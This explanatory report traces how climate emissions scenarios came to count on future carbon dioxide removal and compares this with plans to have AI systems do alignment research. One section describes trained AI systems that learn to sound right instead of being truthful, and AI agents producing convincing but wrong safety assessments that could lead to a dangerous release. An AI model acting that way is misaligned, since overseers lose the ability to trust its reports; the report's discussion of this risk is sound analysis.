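# Climate scenarios that counted on future carbon removal, and what they imply for plans to have AI systems solve alignment

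## Carbon budgets, carbon removal and automated alignment research

Carbon dioxide removal is human activity that takes carbon dioxide (CO2) out of the air and stores it durably, for instance in forests, soils or rock deep underground. It is called "negative emissions" in older writing. Since the 2000s, researchers who write the emissions scenarios behind climate targets have assumed that later generations will remove billions of tonnes of CO2 a year, much of it with technologies that barely existed when the scenarios came out. Critics argue that this assumption let governments postpone cutting emissions. Defenders answer that the scenarios only explored what would follow from stated conditions, and that the world needs removal anyway.

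People who work on AI now have a similar argument. Some of them plan to have future AI systems do much of the research needed to make advanced AI safe. In both cases, people leave necessary work until a technology that does not yet exist can do it, which this report calls "deferral". The climate case is older and has a technical vocabulary.

### Why the total matters more than the yearly rate

Land and ocean absorb about 56% of the CO2 that people emit each year, a share that has barely changed in six decades, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The rest stays in the air, and natural processes take centuries or longer to clear most of it, so the amount in the air keeps growing even if emissions hold steady or fall gently. Methane, another greenhouse gas, breaks down within a decade or so, which means that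 a constant rate of methane emissions leads to a roughly constant amount in the air. The Global Carbon Project, a research consortium that tallies emissions every year, expects fossil CO2 emissions to drop by 0.4% in 2026. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that the concentration of CO2 will still reach 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level.

Warming closely follows the total amount of CO2 that people have emitted. A chart in the IPCC's 2021 assessment plots warming since the late nineteenth century against cumulative CO2 emissions since 1850, and the result is nearly a straight line. Its slope, which the South African consultancy Eighty20 restates in *Carbon Overload*, is about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Any temperature limit therefore corresponds roughly to a total amount of CO2, and the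 year in which people emit it matters little. The carbon budget is the part of that total that people can still emit, net of removal, for a given chance of staying under the limit.

The size of the remaining carbon budget depends heavily on the chance of success required, because the amount of warming per tonne of CO2 is uncertain. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* estimates that the world can emit another 130 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. For an 83% chance, the budget is 30 billion tonnes, which the world emits in less than nine months. These budgets count only CO2, but their calculation allows for warming from methane and other pollutants, so they would also change if that warming differed from what was expected.

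### A worked sum

In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project estimated the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes of CO2 and the year's emissions at 43.3 billion. Fossil fuels and cement accounted for 38.2 billion tonnes of those emissions, and deforestation and other land-use change for 5.1 billion. At that rate the budget would last about three and a half years.

The emissions figure is a fairly tight projection. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range for fossil emissions from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and adds that land-use emissions are harder to estimate. The budget is less certain. A year earlier, the Global Carbon Project put it at 170 billion tonnes from January 2026 for a 50% likelihood, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). Another year of emissions should have reduced that to below 130 billion,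 so re-estimation must have added back at least 20 billion. Climate Change Tracker instead reports a budget of 130 billion tonnes, and subtracting 2026's emissions leaves under 90 billion, or two years' worth. At every likelihood it considers, the budget runs out within ten years.

The world may use up the carbon budget for 1.5°C and cross 1.5°C in different years, because other gases and delayed effects of past CO2 also affect the temperature. Forster and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025 and was adding 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, warming would reach 1.5°C around 2030.

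Suppose governments promise to remove 10 billion tonnes a year from 2051 to 2100, or 500 billion tonnes in all. The budget is for net emissions, so each tonne of promised removal permits one more tonne of emissions, and the total allowed rises from 150 billion to 650 billion tonnes. The table below shows how this changes the cuts needed from 2027 on.

| | No removal promised | 500 billion tonnes promised for 2051–2100 |
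|---|---|---|
| CO2 that people may still emit | 150 billion tonnes | 650 billion tonnes |
| Time left at the 2026 rate | 3.5 years | 15 years |
| Time to reach zero, cutting by the same amount every year | about 7 years | about 30 years |
| Size of each yearly cut | 6.2 billion tonnes | 1.4 billion tonnes |

The promise of removal immediately lowers the required annual cut from 14% of present emissions to about 3%, although no removal has to happen before 2051. If the removal never comes, the world will have emitted 500 billion tonnes more than the budget allowed, which at the slope given above means a little over 0.2°C of extra warming.

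This is simplified arithmetic. It leaves out the removal that already goes on, and it treats a tonne taken out in 2080 as an exact cancellation of a tonne emitted in 2030, which is only approximately true of the climate and not true at all of the damage done in between. But 10 billion tonnes a year is an ordinary figure for the field. In the most ambitious scenarios that Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026) assembled in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, the median removal is 8.8 billion tonnes in 2050 and 15.3 billion in 2100, against roughly 2.2 billion today. ("CDR" is the usual abbreviation for carbon dioxide removal.)

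### Net zero, residual emissions and overshoot

Because warming follows cumulative CO2 emissions, it more or less stops when that total stops growing. This happens at net zero, when removal equals the CO2 people still emit. The IPCC's 2021 report concluded that holding warming to any chosen level requires at least net-zero CO2 and strong reductions in other greenhouse gases, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). This physical finding applies to limits of 2°C or 3°C as much as to 1.5°C.

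Even at net zero, some emissions are expected to remain, and removal must balance them. These residual emissions are the ones people judge too hard or too costly to eliminate, usually from agriculture, heavy industry, aviation and shipping. In the most ambitious scenarios of Gidden and colleagues, between 7.1 and 13.3 billion tonnes of removal a year offset these emissions when CO2 reaches net zero. The figure is less certain than it looks, because what counts as residual depends partly on judgements about costs decades ahead and about which activities people would be willing to give up.

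Overshoot means exceeding a temperature limit for some decades and then returning below it by removing more CO2 than is emitted. The worked example includes an overshoot. With equal yearly cuts, emissions fall to just under 9 billion tonnes a year by the start of 2051, when removal of 10 billion tonnes a year begins. By then the world has emitted about 470 billion tonnes more than its budget, enough for about 0.2°C of extra warming, so warming peaks near 1.7°C. Removal over the next 50 years offsets the excess.

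The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) calls passing 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable" in its 2026 report on the gap between pledges and targets. Even the report's lowest overshoot pathway peaks at 1.7–1.8°C mid-century, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That pathway needs global emissions to fall by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 while removal grows. Countries' current pledges, fully carried out, would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. All the pathways that Gidden and colleagues count as compatible with the Paris Agreement also pass 1.5°C in the early 2030s and come back by 2100. In the most ambitious ones, the temperature falls 0.24 to 0.37°C from its peak, partly because of methane cuts rather than removal.

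### How people remove carbon dioxide

Conventional carbon removal stores carbon in forests and soils. People plant trees on land that had none, restore felled forests, or manage existing forests and farmland so that they hold more carbon. These methods are old and comparatively cheap, but they need a lot of land, and a fire, a drought or a change of owner can put the carbon back in the air.

Novel removal covers methods at an early stage. Of these, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) dominated earlier scenarios. It involves growing plants, which take up CO2, burning them for energy, and capturing and burying the CO2 from the exhaust. BECCS is attractive in theory because it supplies energy as well as removing CO2. But it needs water, either cropland or large supplies of plant waste, and suitable rock formations deep underground, with pipelines to reach them.

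Direct air capture removes CO2 without using plants. Machines draw in air and pass it over chemicals that bind CO2, then apply heat or electricity to release it for burial. The process needs little land, but it uses a lot of energy because only about one molecule in 2,300 in the air is CO2 and the machines must handle all the rest. Direct air capture depends on the same kind of underground storage as BECCS.

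Biochar is charcoal made by heating plant material with little oxygen. Farmers can spread it on fields, where it decays far more slowly than the original plants would have. It requires no underground storage, but it competes with BECCS for the same plant matter. Enhanced weathering speeds up a natural reaction in which minerals in certain rocks take up CO2 and store it. Operators grind the rock to powder and spread it on land, which can also be used for crops. Most of the effort goes into mining, grinding and hauling the rock. Measuring how much CO2 the rock has taken up is difficult.

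Ocean-based methods include fertilising plankton, adding alkaline minerals so that seawater absorbs more CO2, and extracting CO2 from seawater directly. They use the sea instead of land to collect or store carbon, but their effects on marine life are poorly understood. A last group of methods stores carbon in long-lived materials, such as timber in buildings, and needs a steady supply of wood or crops.

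These requirements limit how far estimates for the separate methods can be added together. Land planted with new forest cannot also grow energy crops, and land used for either cannot grow food. Estimating the total for 2050 therefore means dividing land, energy and money among all their uses at once.

### Integrated assessment models

Researchers make that division with integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. The modeller supplies a goal, such as 1.5°C in 2100, or a set of policies, along with assumptions about population, economic growth, the current and future cost of each technology, when new technologies become available, and how fast they can spread. The model computes a pathway that meets the goal, often the one it calculates to be cheapest. For each period up to 2100, it reports how much coal, solar power or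 forest there is, how much CO2 people emit and remove, what the pathway costs and how warm it gets.

Such a pathway describes one way of reaching the target if its assumptions hold, and Gidden and colleagues stress that its makers do not intend it as a prediction. The results depend heavily on those assumptions. Eight modelling teams ran the same three scenarios for their comparison, under common instructions, yet in the most ambitious scenario novel removal in 2100 ranged from 4.7 to 17.8 billion tonnes a year. The results also depend on which removal methods a model includes. Among the 540 scenarios in the first edition of the same assessment, 96% represented BECCS, 27% represented direct air capture, and only one represented biochar.

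Changing the goal or its timing has a similar effect on the results. When the teams postponed the highest ambition by ten years, peak warming rose by about 0.15°C, and median removal in 2100 rose from 15.3 to 23.6 billion tonnes a year. Removal at the end of the century makes up for the lost decade, partly because the model discounts future costs.

### Alignment, and the plan to automate it

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a research problem because developers do not program a modern system's behaviour directly. They train it on very large amounts of data and then reward the outputs they prefer, which produces a huge set of numerical settings that nobody can read like an ordinary program. A system rewarded for answers people approve of may have learned to be truthful or just to sound right, and these often look the same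 on questions people can check. The problem gets harder as systems take on work that their overseers cannot easily judge.

Automated alignment research is alignment research done largely by AI systems, with people directing or checking it. The systems would propose experiments, write and run the code, interpret the results and eventually help make the case that a more powerful successor is safe to use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute call one version, in which AI agents take over a growing fraction of the research as their abilities improve, a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The approach is appealing because the supply of researchers would grow along with the difficulty of the problem. Their paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that much of the research consists of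 tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement errs systematically. AI agents could then produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without any intent to deceive, and developers could release a dangerous system because of it.

Both plans count on a solver that does not yet exist. In the worked example, whether that is reasonable depends on how likely it is that anyone removes the 500 billion tonnes, and on how much more the world emits before 2051 because it expects somebody to. For alignment, it depends on how likely it is that AI systems can do the research in time, and on how much risk developers take on beforehand because they expect this to happen.

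## How emissions scenarios came to rely on future removal

BECCS began as an idea for Swedish paper mills. In 2000 Kenneth Möllersten, a doctoral student in Stockholm, was looking for affordable ways for the pulp and paper industry to emit less CO2. Engineers elsewhere were working on capturing CO2 from fossil-fuel plants and burying it. Möllersten and his supervisor calculated that if a mill that ran on biomass did the same, its emissions would be below zero. Möllersten presented the calculation in Cambridge in April 2001. Michael Obersteiner of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, was in the audience. Obersteiner recalls in Carbon Brief's *Timeline*, a history of the idea, that the two got in touch again a few weeks later and wrote a paper in two weeks.

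David Keith and James Rhodes at Carnegie Mellon University also began studying biomass with carbon capture in late 2000. In April 2001, Keith wrote that he expected modest use of biomass to help repair forests and soils, but that growing energy crops on a large scale would bring no such benefits.

### A reserve against bad news

In *Managing Climate Risk*, published in *Science* in 2001, Obersteiner, Azar and colleagues questioned the usual approach to climate targets, in which governments settle on one safe concentration of greenhouse gases and aim for it. They doubted that anyone could identify the safe level in advance, and wanted governments to keep adjusting their policies as they learned more. A technology that could remove CO2 from the air quickly would be especially valuable if climate change caused catastrophic damage that nobody had foreseen.

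They also added BECCS to some of the IPCC's existing scenarios and found that it might reduce emissions over the century by more than 500 billion tonnes of carbon. That is about 1,800 billion tonnes of CO2, or 42 years of emissions at the 2026 rate.

Obersteiner told Carbon Brief that he had meant BECCS as a backstop. He thought governments should plan to meet an ambitious target without it, but prepare it in case of "bad news from the climate system", such as signs of abrupt change. He said modellers "misused" the concept by putting it in ordinary scenarios. The 2002 follow-up by Obersteiner, Azar and colleagues, *Biomass Energy, Carbon Removal and Permanent Sequestration*, supports his account. Its subtitle describes BECCS as a "real option", which in finance is an investment that gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to do something later.

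The 2001 letter is less clear. It does not warn against postponing emission cuts in the hope of later removal, and it anticipates "increasing deployment" of BECCS alongside a shift to cleaner fuels. Its headline number also came from adding BECCS to ordinary scenarios, as modellers later did.

### How the 2.6 scenario became a standard

Modelling teams took up BECCS around 2005, according to Detlef van Vuuren of the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, whose team was among the first. New estimates of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases had made existing scenarios look too weak, since even the lowest gave at best a 50% chance of staying within 2°C. In *Stabilizing greenhouse gas concentrations at low levels*, van Vuuren, den Elzen and colleagues (2007) used the agency's IMAGE model to explore lower concentrations, but reached the lowest only "subject to specific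 assumptions".

Researchers label such scenarios by radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap, measured in watts per square metre. The two lowest IMAGE scenarios ended the century at 2.6 and 2.9 watts. Van Vuuren says the 2.6 scenario used negative emissions and the 2.9 scenario did not.

In 2006 the IPCC decided to leave the writing of new scenarios to researchers. In September 2007 it brought more than 130 people, including government officials and staff of development banks and campaign groups, to the Dutch town of Noordwijkerhout to agree on a small standard set that all climate modellers would run. The consortium of modelling teams proposed the 2.9 scenario as the lowest of the set, but many participants wanted 2.6, which better fitted the emission cuts politicians were discussing for 2050. Researchers were also interested in the 2.6 scenario's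 late period of net removal.

Weyant, Azar and colleagues (2009) record the objections to the 2.6 scenario in *Report of 2.6 Versus 2.9 Watts/m2 RCPP Evaluation Panel*. No other team had reproduced it, and the IMAGE team itself asked for time to check it, particularly its treatment of bioenergy. Climate modellers also expected the warming in the 2.6 and 2.9 scenarios to be virtually indistinguishable.

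The meeting chose 2.6 on the condition that an expert panel found it technically sound and at least two other teams reproduced it. The organisers told those teams to include bioenergy and carbon capture, and to avoid assumptions such as dramatic changes in diet or a severe economic collapse. Four models, including IMAGE, then produced the scenario. This showed that several models could reach 2.6 watts with BECCS, but it was weak evidence about other routes because the organisers had ruled some of them out.

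In March 2009 the panel, which included Christian Azar, a co-author of the 2001 letter, unanimously called the 2.6 scenario robust. It added that anyone who used the scenario should explain its assumptions. The scenario assumed that nearly all countries would cooperate, that cuts would begin worldwide in 2013, and that global emissions would peak around 2020. It also assumed that every major energy technology, including BECCS, would be feasible and politically acceptable on a large scale within a decade or two. An appendix by the IMAGE team and IIASA's modellers reported that without BECCS neither of their models could reach 2.6 watts, though they could still reach 2.9.

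Moss and Elgizouli (2009), in *Report from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium Expert Group regarding RCP3-PD*, confirmed the choice of the 2.6 pathway to the IPCC on behalf of the meeting's steering committee. They quoted the panel's finding that the scenario was sound and reproducible. They left out the next sentence, in which the panel strongly recommended that a full description of the technological and institutional challenges accompany the scenario "whenever it is used". They also wrote that the committee made "no judgment" on the panel's other conclusions. The panel's report was public, but a researcher or official could now use the pathway without coming across the panel's conditions. The IPCC also did not vouch for the choice as it does for its assessments. The meeting report, the IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios*, carries a notice that the IPCC had not formally reviewed it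 and did not necessarily endorse its recommendations.

### From one scenario to nearly all of them

According to van Vuuren, most other teams worked on reproducing the 2.6 scenario after 2007 and added negative emissions to their models to do it. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, completed in 2014, had 116 scenarios in the lowest group. In *Betting on negative emissions*, Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014) counted 101 of these in which global net emissions fell below zero after 2050. All 101 must have used removal, and some of the other 15 may have too, since a scenario can use BECCS and still emit more than it removes.

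In scenarios that kept warming below 2°C, BECCS removed 2 to 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2050, and often up to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. Fuss and colleagues put the carbon budget for a 66% chance of staying below 2°C at no more than 1,200 billion tonnes from 2015, or about 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time. Removing 1,000 billion tonnes would extend that to about 55 years. Industry was still struggling to build large carbon capture projects of any kind, and critics soon called the reliance on removal a gamble. But pathways without removal were substantially more expensive, which gave modellers a practical reason to keep it.

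In 2015 governments agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C, which made removal even harder to leave out. *The ethics of negative emissions* (Lenzi, 2018) reported that removal was included in 87% of the IPCC's 2°C scenarios and all of its 1.5°C scenarios. The 87% matches the 101 of 116 scenarios in Fuss and colleagues' count, so it is probably a minimum. The 1.5°C scenarios needed between 400 and 1,000 billion tonnes of removal. By the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, completed in the early 2020s, nearly all scenarios that met the Paris goal included removal. Gidden and colleagues found new or restored forests in 98% of them and BECCS in nearly as many.

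### Why the cheapest pathway postpones cuts

Nobody instructed the models to postpone emission cuts. The delay follows from how modellers set up the calculation.

Emissions scenarios usually set their climate target for the end of the century. A 2.6 scenario has to bring forcing to 2.6 watts per square metre in 2100, but forcing can be higher before then. In the runs that IIASA and PBL made for the European Commission, which the 2009 panel reviewed, forcing peaked in mid-century at about 3 watts in IMAGE and 3.5 watts in IIASA's model, and both runs still met the target. A carbon budget for the whole century also lets emissions exceed the budget temporarily, because only the total in 2100 has to fit. The calculations typically leave out the damage that climate change does, so decades of extra warming add nothing to the calculated cost of a pathway.

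Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, compared different ways of specifying the climate target in two models. They found that the amount of net removal depended "to a large extent" on the choice.

The model computes the cheapest pathway that meets a given target. If cutting emissions is the only option, the cuts have to be deep and early. Once the modeller adds a technology that can remove CO2 later in the century, a tonne removed in 2080 counts the same towards the total as a tonne avoided today, and the model uses whichever is cheaper. Lenzi cites a comparison in which scenarios without removal had 9.1 billion tonnes more emission cuts by 2030 than scenarios with it.

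Deciding whether it is cheaper to cut emissions now or remove CO2 later means comparing costs that fall decades apart. Economists do this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a future cost shrinks for each year of waiting. One common justification is that money set aside today earns interest, so a small sum now can pay a larger bill later. Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding a tonne of CO2 in 2025 costs $50 and removing a tonne in 2080 costs $200. At 5% a year, 55 years of discounting divide the later cost by about 15, so the removal costs about $14 in 2025 terms. It therefore counts as cheaper than the cut, although it costs four times as much when someone pays for it. At 2%, the divisor is about 3 and the removal costs about $67, so the cut is cheaper.

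| Discount rate | Cost in 2025 of a $200 removal in 2080 | Cheaper than a $50 cut? | Removal price in 2080 that would equal a $50 cut in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $67 | No | $149 |
| 3% | $39 | Yes | $254 |
| 5% | $14 | Yes | $732 |
| 6% | $8 | Yes | $1,232 |

With these prices, a model postpones the cut when the discount rate is above about 2.6%. The last column shows why removal does not have to be cheap for a model to choose it. At 5%, a model would still postpone the cut even if removal in 2080 cost $700 a tonne.

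The calculation also treats the removal as certain, so the $14 in the example does not allow for the possibility that nobody builds the plants. Obersteiner complained to Carbon Brief that integrated assessment models are deterministic, meaning that each run has a single outcome. They cannot represent the risk management he had in mind in 2001, when he saw BECCS as a way to deal with an uncertain future.

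### How much the discount rate matters

Modellers typically use discount rates of 5 to 6% a year, in line with market interest rates, while surveys of experts suggest 2 to 3%. Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, argue for the lower range. They note that economists recommend long-term, risk-free rates for problems like climate change, and that a high rate shifts work onto future generations, who will also suffer most of the damage. They add that cost-benefit studies justify very strict climate targets only at low rates, so adopting such a target and then planning for it at a high rate is inconsistent.

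Market rates can also be justified. Companies that build power stations borrow and invest at those rates, so a model meant to reflect their decisions needs a similar rate. Some economists would use separate rates for the two purposes, but the models use one.

Emmerling and colleagues first analyzed a simple mathematical model in which the carbon budget is like a mine with a fixed amount of ore. Under the Hotelling rule, a standard result in economics, the price of such a resource rises each year at the discount rate. With a high discount rate, the carbon price therefore starts low and ends very high, and most of the mitigation happens late in the century.

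They then ran WITCH, a detailed integrated assessment model, with seven carbon budgets, eight discount rates from 1% to 8%, and three assumptions about removal: none, BECCS alone, or BECCS and direct air capture. The model could solve 164 of the 168 combinations. The table shows the results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes from 2011 to 2100 with both removal methods available.

| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
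|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne of CO2 | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne of CO2 | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year of net-zero CO2 | 2072 | 2079 |
| Net removal after that year, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |

The last row is what Emmerling and colleagues call budget overshoot. Net removal over the century differs by about 300 billion tonnes between the two discount rates. The price path is close to what the Hotelling rule predicts, which is that the price grows at the discount rate. Over 80 years, that multiplies the price by about 50 at 5% and about 5 at 2%.

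At the lower rate of 2%, emissions reach net zero seven years later. The model cuts more in the early decades, so it uses up less of the carbon budget and has less of an excess to undo, and emissions can then approach zero more gradually. The later date therefore doesn't mean the pathway is weaker.

These figures come from one model, which is at the high end in its reliance on removal. Across five other models with budgets of about 1,000 billion tonnes, net removal averaged 14% of the budget. In those models a tighter budget made a much bigger difference, and net removal reached 91% at around 400 billion tonnes. The availability of removal also mattered more than the discount rate. Across all the WITCH runs, each extra percentage point in the discount rate raised net removal by about 7% of the budget, while making both removal methods available raised it by 54%. A lower discount rate would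 have considerably reduced the scenarios' reliance on removal but not ended it.

### Lower temperatures on paper, higher emissions

In *The Carbon Removal Obligation*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Bednar (2025) traces the lowest 2100 warming reached by scenarios in successive IPCC reports. It was about 3°C in the 2001 report and 2 to 2.4°C in the 2007 report, which included the first BECCS scenarios. In the Fifth Assessment Report it was 1.5 to 1.7°C, and BECCS had become a standard component even of less ambitious scenarios. A 2018 special report then assessed pathways that ended the century below 1.5°C. Although emissions kept growing and left each new set of scenarios a smaller carbon budget, each set reached a lower temperature. Bednar attributes this largely to removal and overshoot.

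At about 40 billion tonnes of emissions a year, a decade without cuts uses up 400 billion tonnes of the carbon budget. A model can restore all of it by adding 8 billion tonnes of removal a year between 2050 and 2100, and discounting makes that addition look cheap today. Delay therefore increases the removal needed late in the century, while the target still looks achievable. The ten-year delay that Gidden and colleagues modelled had the same effect.

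Removal explains only part of the trend. Few teams had tried to model very low targets before 2005, so some of the change reflects which targets modellers chose to study. In the IIASA and PBL runs, the 2.9 scenario did not need BECCS and had about a 50% chance of staying within 2°C, while the 2.6 scenario needed BECCS and had a 50 to 95% chance. WITCH could solve nearly all of its combinations without removal, but the carbon price in 2020 was roughly 60% lower when both removal methods were available. In some models, then, removal made an already achievable target cheaper to meet. Bednar also warns that the older reports treat emissions from land use inconsistently, which weakens his comparison of emission curves more than his comparison of temperatures.

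### What the models computed and what people assumed

The models could not test the modellers' assumptions. Modellers set the cost and arrival date of BECCS, and assumed that the bioenergy would be carbon-neutral and that countries would cooperate. They also chose the end-of-century target and the discount rate. The choice of discount rate is partly ethical, and according to Emmerling and colleagues, modellers hardly discussed it.

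The 2009 panel distinguished whether a pathway was "technologically sound" from whether it was "contextually sound", meaning that societies could and would carry it out. The teams' model runs addressed technological soundness. The panel mostly had questions about contextual soundness, such as who would pay and whether energy crops would take land from food production in poor countries.

Some people who used the scenarios also assumed that a target was still within reach because a model could meet it. Laurie Laybourn, who runs a think tank on climate risk, says in Bloomberg's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it* (2025) that people used the results "without knowing the assumptions and caveats". He says this gave them political cover to say that 2°C and 1.5°C were possible.

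Möllersten and Obersteiner made a similar complaint in the same article, which appeared in November 2025, during the annual UN climate conference in Brazil. They said they had meant removal to cancel out past emissions, in addition to cuts, but it had led to overconfidence that it could replace any cut that was hard to make. Möllersten found the outcome "quite disheartening" but was not surprised. Obersteiner said they had emphasised that future negative emissions "should never be used as an excuse to delay emission reductions". The 2001 letter does not emphasise this, though the two may well have done so elsewhere, and Obersteiner had already told Carbon Brief that BECCS should be held in reserve.

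Lenzi separates two ways in which removal can displace emission cuts. Modellers widely recognise that this happens inside the models. Researchers dispute how far it has happened in politics, where governments might do less because they expect removal later. The scenarios did little to justify such a delay, since even with BECCS, the 2.6 scenario needed worldwide cuts from 2013 and a peak in emissions around 2020. Fossil emissions rose from 36.1 billion tonnes in 2013 to an estimated 38.2 billion in 2026.

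## The critics' case: promised removal lets cuts be postponed

Critics of the scenarios worry mainly that governments cut emissions less because the scenarios include CO2 removal later. Their case contains four claims: that modellers treated an unproven technology as available, that this was the latest of several such promises, that people who used the scenarios did not notice the assumption, and that the people who save money by waiting are not the ones who would suffer if removal failed. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, someone who expects removal to work can still object to the gamble on moral grounds.

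### An unproven technology treated as available

The best-known statement of the case is *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016), a two-page article in *Science*. Anderson and Peters examined 76 IPCC scenarios with at least a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. The scenarios allowed 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes of further CO2 emissions before temperatures peaked, equal to 15 to 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time. Many also counted on removing a comparable amount. Only one large BECCS demonstration plant existed in 2016, yet many scenarios assumed a mature industry would be expanding from as early as 2030.

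The two researchers gave practical reasons for doubt. Two decades of pilot projects had struggled to show that power stations with carbon capture were viable, even when they burned fossil fuels, which are more uniform than plant matter. Growing the plants would typically take an area one to two times the size of India. The plants to be collected and transported would contain as much as half the energy in the world's primary energy use.

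Anderson and Peters concluded that governments should plan their emission cuts on the premise that removal technologies "will not work at scale". They meant this as a rule for planning, and they accepted continued research and perhaps deployment. Some later writers have missed this. The expert survey *Determining our climate policy future*, for instance, cites them among those who oppose considering removal at all.

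The rule is based on comparing the outcomes in the table below. Anderson and Peters describe the first row, and the second follows from their premise.

| | Removal works as modelled | Removal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Governments weaken cuts because they expect removal | Probably a small, temporary overshoot | Rapid warming, reminiscent of a 4°C pathway |
| Governments cut as if removal will not work | Less warming than planned, at a higher cost than necessary | Warming close to the target |

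Planning without carbon removal looks better when early emissions cuts cost less. Anderson and Peters thought that many cuts, such as those from energy efficiency and renewable power, were available at "little to modest costs".

They also denied that removal is an insurance policy, calling it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". An insurer has to pay if the house burns down, but nobody has to deliver the removal that a scenario assumes. People also buy insurance on top of ordinary precautions, whereas the scenarios made removal part of the main plan and reduced the early cuts to match. Obersteiner's original idea of a reserve technology was closer to insurance. Economists call it "moral hazard" when people take more risks because they are insured, but here people may take the risks without being insured.

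Warming of 4°C would require more than the failure of removal. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, a 2°C plan that counted on 1,000 billion tonnes of removal and got none would lead to roughly 2.45°C. Reaching 4°C would take another 3,400 billion tonnes, or nearly 80 years of emissions at the 2026 rate, if CO2 were the only cause. Governments would therefore have to abandon most of their cuts because they expected removal, which is a much larger effect than the delay in the models. Lackner and colleagues disputed in a published reply that removal had this kind of influence.

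The first claim would be weaker if large plants were storing CO2 at a known price and new ones were opening at the pace the scenarios assumed, or if evidence showed that early cuts cost much more than Anderson and Peters believed. Their premise also has a drawback that they recognised. In *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, the University of Manchester's press release for the article, Anderson said that without removal the 1.5°C goal required the whole world economy to decarbonise within a decade. Ten years later, a government that strictly plans without removal has in effect given up on 1.5°C. It also can't balance its residual emissions unless it makes an exception for forests, which account for most of today's removal.

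### A series of technological promises

Other technologies were supposed to make climate targets affordable before BECCS. McLaren and Markusson's 2020 paper, *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, divides climate policy since about 1990 into five phases. In each, governments and researchers expressed the goal in a new way, accompanied by new technological promises.

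| How people expressed the target | Landmark | Main promises | What followed by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable concentrations, with no number | Rio, 1992 | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power | Britain completed one more nuclear plant, and land use released more carbon than it stored |
| Percentage cuts in emissions | Kyoto, 1997 | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants | Gas mostly added to the world's energy supply instead of replacing coal, and capture got little further than research facilities |
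| Parts per million in the air | Copenhagen, 2009 | Carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants, with BECCS entering the models | Companies built hardly any capture plants |
| Carbon budgets | Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | BECCS | Almost no BECCS |
| Degrees of warming | Paris, 2015 | BECCS, then direct air capture and other removal | Unproven at scale |

According to McLaren and Markusson, the technologies began as cheaper ways to meet a target and became unavoidable as other action fell behind. When BECCS entered the models, it offered an affordable way to reach 350 parts per million of CO2 but looked unnecessary or too expensive for 450. Emissions kept rising, and soon the models could hardly meet even the weaker targets without it. McLaren and Markusson add that a promise lasted if modellers could represent it easily and if it fit the climate target in use at the time. BECCS was easier to model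 than other kinds of removal, and removing CO2 made particular sense once people thought in terms of a carbon budget.

McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise made the costly and unpopular measures already available seem less urgent. Their most concrete example is "CCS-readiness", the promise that a plant could be fitted with carbon capture and storage (CCS) equipment later, which helped companies keep building fossil-fuel power stations. They do not accuse anyone of planning this. Scientists may have made the promises in good faith, and the delay may be visible only in hindsight.

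McLaren (2020), in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, acknowledges that the changing targets might seem to reflect better science, and some of them clearly do. Warming follows cumulative CO2, so people had good reason to adopt carbon budgets whatever technology was in fashion. But better science does not explain why capture plants stayed in the models when companies were not building them.

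The history is also selective. Its examples come mainly from Britain, and McLaren and Markusson say that targets, models and promises did not change in step. They mention renewable power only in passing. A full count of technological promises would have to include those that came true, such as solar power, which became cheap much faster than most forecasters expected and which companies have built on a huge scale.

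A sequence of events cannot establish that the promises caused the delay. Governments that did not want to cut emissions might have found another reason to wait. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, admit that it is "difficult to determine" whether the prospect of removal significantly delays cuts. Markusson, McLaren and colleagues (2022), in *Life in the hole*, still describe mitigation deterrence as a risk. The claim that the promises caused the delay would be weaker if governments without a promised technology had cut emissions just as slowly as those with one.

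McLaren and Markusson also predicted that if politicians kept asking for 1.5°C or 2°C scenarios while the carbon budget ran out, modellers would probably have to add solar radiation management, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. That has not happened in the scenarios Gidden and colleagues assembled in 2026, which still rely on removal and methane cuts.

### Assumptions that became normal by being modelled

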